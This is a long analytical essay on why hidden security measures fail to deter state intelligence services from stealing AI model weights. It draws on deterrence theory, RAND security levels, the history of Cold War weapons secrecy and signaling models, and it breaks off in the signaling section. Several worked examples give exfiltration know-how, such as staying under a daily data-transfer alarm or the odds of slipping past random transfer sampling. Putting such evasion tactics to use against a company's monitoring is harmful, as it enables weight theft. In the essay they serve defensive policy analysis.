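# Why defenses that must stay hidden struggle to deter state attackers

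## What must an attacker believe for deterrence to work?

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by shaping what they expect to happen if they do it. Coleman's *Deterrence* gives the everyday examples of a child who behaves for fear of a scolding and a would-be criminal who holds back for fear of punishment. The systematic theory dates from the Cold War, when American and European strategists had to work out how to keep a stronger Soviet army from invading Western Europe. Governments later applied the theory to computer intrusion. Companies that build advanced AI now face a similar task, because foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal their systems and the companies want to deter them from trying.

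Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes. *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019), a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines deterrence as creating conditions that dissuade adversaries "because they perceive that the costs exceed the benefits". A lock, for example, deters only burglars who expect it to hold. Much of computer security works partly because attackers don't know about it, which makes it harder to use as a deterrent.

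### Defense, denial and punishment

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who gave the field much of its vocabulary, set out to connect two ideas that writers on strategy had kept apart. He used "defense" to mean reducing an enemy's capability to do damage, so that an attack fails or achieves less, and "deterrence" to mean influencing the enemy's intentions so that the attack does not happen. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, describes the first effect as physical and the second as psychological. A company that quietly installs a better intrusion alarm improves its defense immediately, but it deters no one until a potential attacker changes their mind about attacking.

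Snyder also distinguished two kinds of deterrence in a 1959 monograph that Yamashita summarizes. Deterrence by denial rested on the ability to stop an enemy from taking territory, and deterrence by punishment rested on the threat of nuclear retaliation. The terms are no longer tied to territory and nuclear weapons, and *Beyond deterrence* (2023) defines them more broadly. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making the attacker expect it to fail or take too much effort, while deterrence by punishment does so by making the attacker expect to suffer for it afterwards.

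Drawing on Snyder's monograph, Yamashita compares how believable threats of punishment and denial are. Punishment threatens enormous damage, but an attacker may doubt that it will come, since whoever retaliates invites retaliation in turn. Denial threatens less damage with much more certainty. An attacker can also estimate the effects of denial more easily, because a lot of official information about armies is available. No comparable body of official information exists about the inside of an AI company's network, so an attacker has one less reason to believe in denial there.

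Denial still has one advantage over punishment in computer security, because a defense can stop an attack even if the defender doesn't know who is attacking. Uribe and colleagues explain that a threat of punishment works only if it reaches the attacker, the attacker believes it, and the defender can carry it out. To carry it out, the defender must know whom to punish, but victims may take weeks or months to notice an intrusion, and intruders hide their identities.

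Snyder warned that denial and punishment cannot be completely separated. An alarm that detects an intruder during a theft stops the theft, which is denial, and may also identify the thief, which makes punishment possible.

### The attacker's calculation

Suppose that an attacker weighs what it stands to gain against what it stands to lose. It will attempt a theft if

p × V > C + q × L

Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of the prize, C is the cost of trying, q is the chance of being caught, and L is what the attacker loses if caught. Denial lowers p or raises C, while punishment raises q or L. All five quantities are the attacker's own estimates. The real chance of success affects how an attack turns out, but it affects the decision to attack only as far as the attacker knows about it.

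The rule resembles one that the political scientist Alexander George devised and Yamashita reproduces. George multiplied the attacker's costs and damage by the chance of retaliation, and the benefits by the chance of no retaliation. Deterrence was likely to succeed when the attacker believed that the expected losses were larger than the expected benefits. George's version uses a single probability, so the attacker either suffers retaliation or enjoys its gains. A data thief can do both, because the thief keeps the copied data even if investigators name the culprit a year later. For theft, the rule therefore needs separate probabilities for success and capture, and the attacker bears the cost of the operation whether or not anyone notices it.

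As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and the right-hand side, C + q × L, equals 30, as it would for an operation that costs 20 and has a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 100. The attacker then tries whenever it believes its chance of success exceeds 30/1,000, or 3%. Now suppose a company starts with defenses that a capable attacker would beat 20% of the time, then hardens them, meaning that it makes them harder to break whether or not anyone outside can see the change.

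| Situation | Real chance of success | Attacker's estimate | Expected gain, against 30 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 20% | 20% | 200 | Attack |
| Hardening that the attacker does not notice | 1% | 20% | 200 | Attack, which almost always fails |
| Hardening that the attacker knows about and believes | 1% | 1% | 10 | No attack |
| A successful bluff | 20% | 1% | 10 | No attack, while the bluff lasts |

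Hardening that an attacker doesn't notice can still cut a theft's chance of success, say from 20% to 1%, but it doesn't deter the attacker from trying. If the attacker made fifty attempts, each with an independent 1% chance, the odds that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. Fifty may be too many, since an attacker that kept failing would presumably lower its estimate of success at some point. But a defender that relies on the attacker to learn from failure has to withstand repeated attempts until then.

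The attacker's beliefs also have to change enough. If the company persuades the attacker that its chance of success is 5% rather than 20%, the expected gain drops from 200 to 50. That still exceeds 30, the total of the operation's cost and the expected penalty, so the attacker still has reason to attack. Raising that total looks no easier. If the attacker still believes its chance is 20%, the total would have to rise from 30 to at least 200 to deter it.

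The rule is a simplification. It assumes that an intelligence service weighs gains and losses carefully, as a single decision-maker would, when real officials may fear embarrassment more than the rule allows for, or want a success to show their superiors. It also compares attacking with doing nothing, though the same staff could be attacking another target. A service with many other promising targets should count the lost opportunity as part of C.

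### What a thief of model weights gets

The attacker's target is a file, or set of files, containing a model's weights. These are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model without its maker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organization RAND, explains that weights attract thieves because they are the product of vast computing power, a great deal of data and years of accumulated technique. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

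Stolen weights are worth more to a thief than the training costs they save. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) stressed that a thief can remove the safety training a company adds before release, and that the company loses all control over who uses the model and for what. The company also can't take the file back. By 2024, RAND had identified at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked permanently.

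States have a further reason to want the weights, and it grows as models improve. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from a cross-industry group, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect a leading model's value to come increasingly from the research it does inside the company, and less from paying customers. A model that can automate AI research could help build its successors, and Thiergart et al. see strong incentives for governments to acquire such a model or keep rivals from having it, so V in the rule is rising.

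A state can steal a model's weights or the know-how behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, compares the two. Stolen weights give a state a capability it can use immediately, without doing any research, while stolen know-how gives it a better way to build many models if it has the necessary chips and engineers. Know-how is also much harder to guard, because a valuable trick may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation at a party, whereas weights take up terabytes and can be kept on a few closely watched servers. If denial can work anywhere in an AI company, it is most likely to work for weights.

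The cost side of the rule also favors the state. RAND points out that a state that has already bought or developed an attack tool can use it against many targets, so one more operation costs it far less than the tool's price. Security specialists often price an attack by its ingredients, such as $500,000 for a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser, which is therefore misleading for governments. Each use does risk a defender finding and fixing the flaw, which would spoil the tool for other operations. That potential loss belongs in L, along with sanctions and diplomatic trouble. States also have advantages over ordinary thieves such as patience and legal cover at home, but a valuable prize and a cheap attempt are enough on their own to push the threshold down to a few percent.

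### The RAND security levels

The usual measure of how hard the theft would be is a five-level scale that RAND published in the same 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery to armed break-ins. The specialists then judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is defined by the strongest class of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

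| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews, rewards for reported flaws |
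| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Tightly restricted software for touching the weights, decoy systems, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, specialists experienced with intelligence agencies, four independent layers |
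| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, severe limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since relabeled these WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel scale for know-how. The definitions for weights are the same.

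State attackers in the ordinary sense begin at SL4. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run SL4-sized operations more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers the handful of operations that a government cares about most. If the 30 in the illustrative case means $30 million, it falls between the budgets of these two classes. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected reaching it to require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart guessed that in May 2025 most leading companies were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3.

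RAND's security levels describe the actual chance that an attack succeeds, not the attacker's estimate of that chance. The definitions are also imprecise. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading institutions, while the wording for SL5 is more cautious, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. RAND attaches no percentages, but "most" can mean far less than 97%, the failure rate that the attacker in the illustrative case would have to expect before being deterred. A system could stop four out of five operations, meet the definition of its level on any fair reading, and still seem well worth attacking to a state that knew exactly how good the system was.

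Specialists also disagree about how much protection the higher levels would provide. Some of those RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If specialists can disagree this much about the same list of measures, a foreign planner who had the list could arrive at almost any estimate.

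### Why a company cannot simply announce its strength

A company that has reached SL4 can deter the intelligence services that SL4 should stop only if they hear that it has reached SL4 and believe it.

An attacker who reads a description of the defenses can learn which routes to abandon and which deserve time and money. RAND accepts that companies hold security information that they cannot "effectively or responsibly communicate externally". Its SL4 benchmark, the first aimed at states, includes "designating sensitive details of the weight security system" among the required measures. A company that publishes those details may persuade some attackers that their chances are poor while improving the chances of the most careful one. If that attacker can tell that its chances have improved, publishing the details has also failed to deter it.

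If a company instead keeps its defenses secret, outsiders cannot check how strong they are. A company at SL2 can announce that it protects its models against the most sophisticated adversaries as easily as a company at SL4 can. RAND wants companies and policymakers to share an understanding of how security measures translate into actual security, which requires details that companies at the higher levels have the most reason to withhold. An intelligence service that reads only the announcement has no reason to revise its estimate, so if it was going to attack on an estimate of 20%, it still will.

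## Why does revealing a defense weaken it, and when is it worth revealing anyway?

Cryptographers and soldiers have opposite rules about secrecy. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, one of which requires that a system cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of this rule, which is that a cipher's security must rest only on the choice of key, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas adds that every secret is a point where a security system could fail, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

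Soldiers assume that revealing a defense weakens it. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) opens with the example of a military base, which doesn't publish the location of its booby traps. But military secrecy about equipment is more recent than it seems. Brodie's *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, an article from the early Cold War, describes how nineteenth-century engineering journals printed cross-sections of new naval guns and discussed the faults of new warships. The German arms maker Krupp invited foreign artillery experts to its testing ground. By 1906, when Britain built the battleship Dreadnought in secret, this openness was disappearing. Brodie thought that governments had gone from disclosing weapons out of habit to hiding them out of habit, and wanted them to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each disclosure.

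### What decides between the two rules

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to work out when a defense should be revealed and when it should be hidden. He compared a high wall with a pit covered by leaves. Attackers can see the wall from far away and decide whether an attack is worth trying, and seeing it doesn't make it easier to climb. The pit works only on someone who doesn't know where it is. If an intruder jumps clear, or falls in and radios a friend, the pit won't work next time.

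Swire concluded that hiding a defense is most useful when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and can't pass on what they learn. He gave the example of a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them booby-trapped to freeze the program permanently. A hacker who has one copy and guesses has an eleven-in-twelve chance of losing it on the first try. A hacker who can copy the program freely loses a few copies, finds the safe way in and tells everyone else. Attackers can easily make repeated attempts like this on firewalls, mass-market software and ciphers, which is why computer scientists distrust "security through obscurity". A defender can recover some surprise by moving the traps at random between attacks, so that even a complete map of their old positions doesn't help the next attacker.

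Disclosure can also help the defense, because outsiders find flaws and other defenders learn what to fix. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Under this model, information that mostly helps attackers should stay secret, as in the military, and information that mostly helps defenders should be published, as in open source. Information that greatly helps both should be shared carefully among defenders, and information that helps neither can be public.

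Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks its variables only as high or low. Defenders can rarely measure one of those variables, how much an attacker learns from each attack. The security specialist Dave Aitel (2004) made a sharper objection to Swire's conclusion that computer security and physical security don't necessarily differ. He replied that people can tell whether someone has stolen their chair but may not know whether someone has hacked them. This is a serious problem for hidden defenses, because a company may go on trusting an alarm setting that an intruder read months ago, whereas a guard can see that an intruder has found the pit.

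An AI company guarding model weights falls between Swire's cases. Anyone can probe its login pages every day with little effort, so secrecy adds little there. The alarms around the weights are more like his example of an air defense network, which attackers can't fully test before the real attack. A foreign intelligence service has to get past many other obstacles before it reaches those alarms, and every attempt risks exposure. It keeps records and can use what it learns from a failed attempt in the next one, though it won't post its findings on a hacker forum. Swire advised defenders facing an enemy this determined to assume that it will learn of any flaw they know about.

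### What an attacker gains from each kind of knowledge

Kerckhoffs divided a cipher into a public system and a secret key. A company's security measures don't divide as neatly, but some lose much more of their effectiveness than others when an attacker learns about them.

| Kind of measure | Example | What an attacker gains by knowing | What the defense loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural limits | Two employees must approve any copying of the weights | Knows that recruiting one employee isn't enough | Little, because the limit still binds |
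| Settings | The amount of outgoing data that triggers an alarm | Knows how much it can take unnoticed | Most of the setting's value, until the defender changes it |
| Detection and decoys | A fake weights file that raises an alarm when someone opens it | Knows what to avoid | Nearly everything if the attacker can identify the fake, less if it knows only that fakes exist |
| Known gaps | An old server that the company hasn't yet replaced | Has a way in | The ignorance that was protecting it |

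Structural limits are like Swire's wall because they still hold when attackers know about them. Suppose that a model's weights fill one terabyte, and that the only link out of the secure network carries one megabit per second. Copying the file takes about 93 days. A thief who knows this can compress the file, look for another route such as a stolen disk, or give up, but can't make the link faster. Publishing the cap saves the thief from wasting effort on a quick download, but it also makes the theft look harder, which may deter the attempt. Some AI companies already publish limits of this kind. Part of the measure should still stay secret, as a cipher's key does. For example, a company can announce that two people must approve a transfer without saying who they are.

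Revealing a defense's settings can help an attacker avoid it. If an alarm goes off when an account sends out more than 10 gigabytes in a day, a thief who knows the limit can send 9 gigabytes a day and steal a terabyte in 112 days. Without knowing the limit, the thief has to guess, and may guess too high and set off the alarm.

Whether to publish a sampling rate is less clear-cut, because knowing the rate doesn't tell a thief which transfers reviewers will randomly pick. Suppose reviewers inspect a random 5% of outgoing transfers. If a thief splits the file into 100 transfers, the chance that reviewers inspect none of them is about 0.6% (0.95^100). If the thief needs only five large transfers, the chance is 77%. Publishing the rate would therefore discourage a thief who has to make many transfers but encourage one who needs only a few. A company that inspects half of all transfers could publish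 its rate much more safely, since five transfers would all escape inspection only about 3% of the time.

Swire thought that detection was the one area where the case for secrecy remained intact in the move from the physical world to computers. Attackers discover a hidden pit when someone falls in, but they learn little about a hidden camera even from repeated attacks. The defender usually gives the camera away by using what it recorded. British codebreakers faced this problem in the First World War when they deciphered the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain wanted the Americans to see the telegram without Germany realizing that its code was broken, so it made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government.

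A company that wants to show that it catches intruders has to take a similar risk. Shostack + Friends Blog (2013) proposed limiting that risk by publishing the attacks that the defender detects, but keeping a random 20 to 50% of them secret and delaying the rest by a random time, until after the cleanup. An attacker whose operation never appeared in the reports then couldn't conclude that it had gone unnoticed. Attackers whose operations did appear would still learn that something had caught them, and a careful intelligence service could compare several cases to work out what it was. A company that uses decoys can be vaguer, admitting that it has them without saying where. Researchers have run experiments to test whether that alone makes intruders more cautious.

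A company has almost no reason to publish a known gap in its own network. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws whose disclosure was limited. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets, and it increased the risk of a first attack after the report. When a flaw in widely used software is published, thousands of users at least learn what to repair. But only the company can repair a gap in its own network, and it already knows about the gap.

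Companies also keep quiet about defenses for reasons unrelated to attackers, so their silence is poor evidence that disclosure would be dangerous. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as two largely independent questions. A company might hide a robust structural limit to avoid showing rivals how its research network is organized, or because the limit would look weak beside theirs.

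### Invisible doomsday machines

Political scientists have a theory of the same conflict for weapons. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has secretly built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the country is attacked with nuclear weapons. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that the machine would have worked just as well after an announcement, so keeping it secret lost its deterrent effect and gained the Soviets nothing. Real governments have a harder problem with what Green and Long call clandestine capabilities, which may stop working once an adversary knows about them. One example is the alleged American ability to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these methods exploit, it could fix them.

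A government with such a capability faces the same dilemma as an AI company with secret defenses. It deters no one if it keeps the capability secret, and an adversary may not believe an announcement without proof. A demonstration might convince the adversary but could also help it counter the capability, which would then be useless for both war and deterrence.

Speaking on a podcast from the journal International Security (2021), Austin Long described a further worry. When neither side can say what it is really able to do, both may be too optimistic about how a war would go, which makes deterrence more likely to fail. Scholars had generally assumed that states would always conceal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that states should sometimes reveal them, and give two conditions that make it more likely:

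- The state could duplicate the capability, so losing it would do limited damage.
- The adversary would struggle to respond with countermeasures.

Green and Long illustrate the extremes with two cases from the early 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a program called CANOPY WING for interfering with the Soviet command system, including its control of nuclear forces. The Americans kept it secret because it promised a great advantage in war and the Soviets could apparently have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published its intercepts of Soviet air defense communications to show that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept those voice messages was useful but hardly unique. It would also have been expensive for the Soviets to change their procedures and encryption,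 and their air defense force was likely to resist an overhaul. The theory doesn't settle whether to reveal a capability that falls between these extremes, either because it is irreplaceable but slow to counter or because it is replaceable but quick to counter.

The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. Long argued that in a major war a state will use what it has. In a crisis it might reveal something to make the adversary back down, but the adversary can then repair the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later, unless the state has secured its political gains. Long therefore expected revelation to be most useful in prolonged peacetime competition. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, are more favorable to revelation in a crisis. They argue that it can be worthwhile as a substitute for military action, a way to reduce the risks of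 brinkmanship, or compensation for weakness on the battlefield.

### The submarine evidence

Green and Long's main historical evidence is the American effort to track Soviet submarines armed with nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was good at finding them. Long said that American officials regarded this ability as unique because few other sources could give such good warning of Soviet preparations for a major war. They also thought the Soviets could fix the problem fairly easily if they understood it. Both of the theory's conditions favored secrecy, and the Americans guarded the ability closely.

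John Walker's spy ring inside the US Navy then gave the secret away. The Soviets radically changed their submarine program, building longer-range missiles so that submarines could stay near home, where Soviet forces could protect them, instead of approaching the American coast. The United States took years to recover some of its ability to track them.

By the 1980s, American officials were talking much more openly about hunting Soviet submarines, including in testimony to Congress. Long attributed the change to officials' growing confidence that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines, even if they knew a lot about how the Americans found them. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim had been to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial power that was too high to climb. Long judged the policy "fairly effective".

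In the 1960s the Soviets found out and responded, which is strong evidence that disclosure can destroy a capability. The 1980s case is weaker evidence that disclosure deters. Officials may well have believed that the Soviets couldn't build quiet submarines, but they were at least partly wrong. CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines* records that a new class of Soviet attack submarine, the Akula, entered service between 1983 and 1986 and was nearly as quiet as American ones. The US Navy made its strategy of hunting missile submarines public in January 1986. Cote's history of antisubmarine warfare also dates the arrival of truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s.

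The older Soviet missile submarines didn't become quieter when the Akula appeared, so the Americans may still have been right about most of the fleet. But they had to forecast whether the Soviets could respond, and even after decades of studying them, they misjudged it so badly that the countermeasure was arriving as the publicity peaked. It is also hard to say how much difference the publicity made. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) attributes the Soviet retreat to home waters to better missiles and a longstanding preference for defense, as well as to Western submarine hunting.

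### Stealth aircraft and selective disclosure

The history of American stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar, shows governments choosing what to reveal and when. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) quotes Ronald Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth: "There's no deterrence in a black program." A black program is one whose existence the government keeps secret.

The US Air Force began its program to build the F-117 stealth attack aircraft in November 1978. In August 1980 the defense secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States was developing stealth technology but didn't disclose that it was building a combat aircraft. The F-117 became operational in October 1983, but the Pentagon didn't unveil it until November 1988. Twelve days later it displayed the B-2, a larger stealth bomber that hadn't yet flown. Secrecy was the Air Force's first priority for the B-2,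 ahead of performance, schedule and cost, and added perhaps 10 to 15% to its price.

The Americans had unusually good reasons to expect a slow Soviet response. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar designer, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. A 1985 intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least a decade. According to Mahnken, the Soviet military increased its air defense budget by 8% a year after the F-117's deployment. He counts such spending as a success because money spent on radars and interceptors wasn't available for offensive weapons.

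It is unclear how much of this was due to disclosure. The increase began with the aircraft's deployment, five years before the public saw it, and the Soviets had been able to read about stealth research in the American press since 1975. Politics also influenced the timing. Brown made his announcement partly to deflect criticism of the Carter administration for canceling another bomber, and the Reagan administration delayed the F-117's unveiling until just after the 1988 election. Still, the case shows that a government can reveal a weapon and still use it effectively. The F-117 was central to the air campaign against Iraq in 1991, and Serbian air defenses first shot one down in 1999, more than a decade after the unveiling.

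Mahnken proposes five considerations for deciding whether to reveal a capability: how the competitor will see it, how the competitor's bureaucracy will react, how fast the competitor could counter it, how much effort that would take, and how easily the revealing state can take the next step itself.

Governments can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In Holmes's example, a navy convinces its rivals that it can hit ships from several hundred miles away without publishing its missile's technical details. Green and Long describe an American campaign in the 1980s that apparently let the Soviets know that stealth worked while feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

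Brodie explained that the most important secret about a weapon is often that it exists. An enemy who knows that much gains little more until it obtains blueprints, production methods or an actual model, so a government can say more about the weapon without helping the enemy much. Brodie warned against revealing anything that an enemy could counter quickly. In rare cases, though, revealing it might be worthwhile if it made an attacker postpone an attack and the delay gave the defender a chance of avoiding the war altogether.

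### The objection about diffusion

Other states may respond to a revealed weapon by copying it as well as by countering it. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the danger that the technology will spread. An adversary that can't counter a weapon may still decide to build one, and so may countries that the revealing state never meant to impress. For example, Brodie thought that the bombing of Hiroshima gave the Soviets an intense desire to copy the atomic bomb, and Mahnken notes that the openly developed American B-1 bomber influenced the design of a Soviet bomber.

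Green and Long responded in the same exchange. Defenders of their theory could make two replies. First, the theory already allows for some diffusion, since Long attributed American secrecy in the 1960s partly to the expectation that Soviet submarine technology would soon catch up. Second, a state can reveal an effect and hide the mechanism, which gives imitators less to work with. Neither reply removes the risk entirely, because knowing that something is possible helps whoever tries it next.

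It is often good for defenses to spread. If one AI company publishes a good way to limit how fast data can leave its network and other companies adopt it, thieves have fewer easy targets. A rival state could also use the method to make its own models harder for other governments to spy on, but that is much less worrying than the spread of a weapon.

### From weapons to defenses

The two conditions for revealing a weapon are still useful for deciding whether to reveal a defense. Revealing a measure is less risky for a company if other layers would do the same job and if attackers would need a long time to get around it. But defenses differ from submarines and bombers in ways that affect whether these conditions are met.

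The biggest difference is how quickly an adversary can adapt. The Soviets needed years to design quieter submarines or new radars, but an intruder who is already inside a company's network and learns the alarm threshold can stay below it the same day, without building anything. Long thought an adversary could fix software weaknesses quickly, perhaps by changing a few lines of code, and getting around a known setting can be even easier. By his criteria, a company should almost never reveal a setting it relies on.

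But the company can move quickly too. It can change an alarm threshold in an afternoon and move a decoy the next morning, while a submarine fleet takes far longer to rebuild. Mahnken's question about the next step therefore matters more for defenses than for weapons. A company that frequently changes its settings loses less when one leaks, provided it knows about the leak or changes them on a schedule. It also gains less by publishing them, since the attacker has no reason to base a decision on a figure that may be out of date.

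Structural limits still work after an attacker learns about them, so the theory of clandestine capabilities doesn't apply to them. They are closer to the new tank or missile that Green and Long give as an example of an ordinary weapon. A company that built more of its defense from such limits could safely reveal more of it. But the limits would also slow down the company's own researchers, who have to work within the same bandwidth caps and approval rules as a thief.

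An attacker's response to a revealed defense also helps the defender less. Mahnken welcomed Soviet spending on air defense because it left less to spend on attack. An intelligence service that learns of a strong defense may instead spend more on attacking it, by recruiting a second insider or developing new tools. The extra cost may discourage some attempts, but a service that pays it will be better prepared when it tries again.

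A company also can't easily lock in its gains, which was Long's condition for revealing something in a crisis. No settlement ends the threat of theft, and the attacker can look for a way around a revealed defense for as long as the weights are worth stealing. But the weights won't be worth stealing forever. If a better model will soon replace the one a company is guarding, a disclosure that delays an attack for a year or two may be enough. Brodie made a similar point about the atomic bomb. Scientists who said it held no real secret were right that the Soviets would build one eventually, but he thought they underrated the political value of delay.

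Secrecy can weaken a defender even if no attacker ever learns of the hidden defense. In Brodie's account, Britain relied too heavily on Asdic, its device for detecting submarines underwater, and so built too few escort ships, partly because secrecy prevented general discussion of the device's limits. Holmes adds that people who never practice with a secret weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. Mahnken blames secrecy for France's poor results with the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, in its 1870 war with Prussia, though Brodie notes that officers from several European armies, including Prussia's, had already inspected the gun in Brussels. Green and Long report that many players in American war games lack clearance for the most secret programs, so organizers ask them to trust that certain capabilities, which one participant called "magic pixie dust", exist and will work. Similarly,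 engineers at an AI company who don't know about a secret alarm may switch off a system it depends on.

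## What makes a claim of strong security believable?

An AI company that has decided which defenses it can safely reveal still has to convince attackers that those defenses are real. Announcing "we are well defended" won't convince them on its own, because a poorly defended company could say the same thing just as easily. Game theorists call such a claim cheap talk.

Cheap talk can still be informative when neither side gains from a lie. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) credits Crawford and Sobel with showing that communication can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. For instance, drivers trust each other's turn signals because hardly anyone gains by faking one. But well-defended and badly defended companies both want foreign intelligence services to stay away, so both will claim to be strong.

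People sometimes respond to words alone. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a wargame called Tantalus in which 1,090 players chose an action, heard any threats from other players and could then change their minds. Threats were as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as a planned conventional attack. But these were threats of punishment, and a company that relies on denial has to convince attackers that its defenses work.

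### When attackers can't tell strong from weak

Suppose there are two kinds of AI company, or lab. A state's attack succeeds 1% of the time against a hard lab and 40% of the time against a soft one, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Economists call this situation pooling. If 30% of labs are hard, the attacker's chance of success against a lab picked at random is

0.30 × 1% + 0.70 × 40% = 28.3%

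In the earlier example, with a prize worth 1,000 and costs of 30, the attacker tried whenever it put its chance of success above 3%. It will therefore attack any of these labs, including the hard ones it would leave alone if it could recognize them. Further hardening doesn't help the hard labs stand out. If all the hard labs cut the attacker's chance from 1% to 0.1%, its average chance across all the labs would fall only to 28.0%.

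To find out what would deter the attacker, let h be the share of labs that it believes are hard. Its estimate falls below 3% when

h × 1% + (1 − h) × 40% < 3%

which requires h to be more than 37/39, or about 95%. If the attacker thinks that even one lab in ten is soft, its estimate is 4.9% and it attacks.

A single lab could escape the pool with very strong evidence that it is hard. The attacker starts with odds of 3 to 7 that the lab is hard and would be deterred only by odds of at least 37 to 2. By Bayes' rule, the evidence must be about 43 times as likely to come from a hard lab as from a soft one. If every hard lab can produce the evidence, it is strong enough only if at most about 2.3% of soft labs can produce it too. A certificate that one soft lab in ten could obtain would lower the attacker's estimate to 8.4%, a large drop but not enough to deter it.

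### Signals that weak labs can't afford

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how strong parties can set themselves apart. He considered an employer who can't tell which applicants will be productive. Less productive applicants are worth 1 to the employer, and more productive ones are worth 2. Getting an amount of education y costs a less productive applicant y in money and effort, but a more productive one only y/2.

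Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive person gets 1 without the education and 2 − y* with it, so they won't get it if y* is above 1. A more productive person gets 2 − y*/2 with the education, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups completely, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If the requirement is below 1, everyone meets it and the employer learns nothing.

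A costly signal works because only the strong can bear its cost. A signal that costs the strong and the weak the same can't separate them, however high the cost. Spence also pointed out that a signal may be informative for some jobs but not others, because its cost may depend on one ability and not another. Similarly, a lab that easily passes a routine office security inspection may have shown that it can keep out petty criminals, but passing is weak evidence that it can keep out an intelligence service.

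### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied this reasoning to states that want others to believe their threats and promises. He distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by incurring them up front, for example by mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by making it costly to back down later, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. He acknowledged that the model's reason for ruling out bluffs doesn't seem to hold in every real case.

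A lab could sink costs by spending $500 million on an isolated, heavily guarded data center. It could tie its hands by promising to pay its customers $500 million if anyone steals its model weights.

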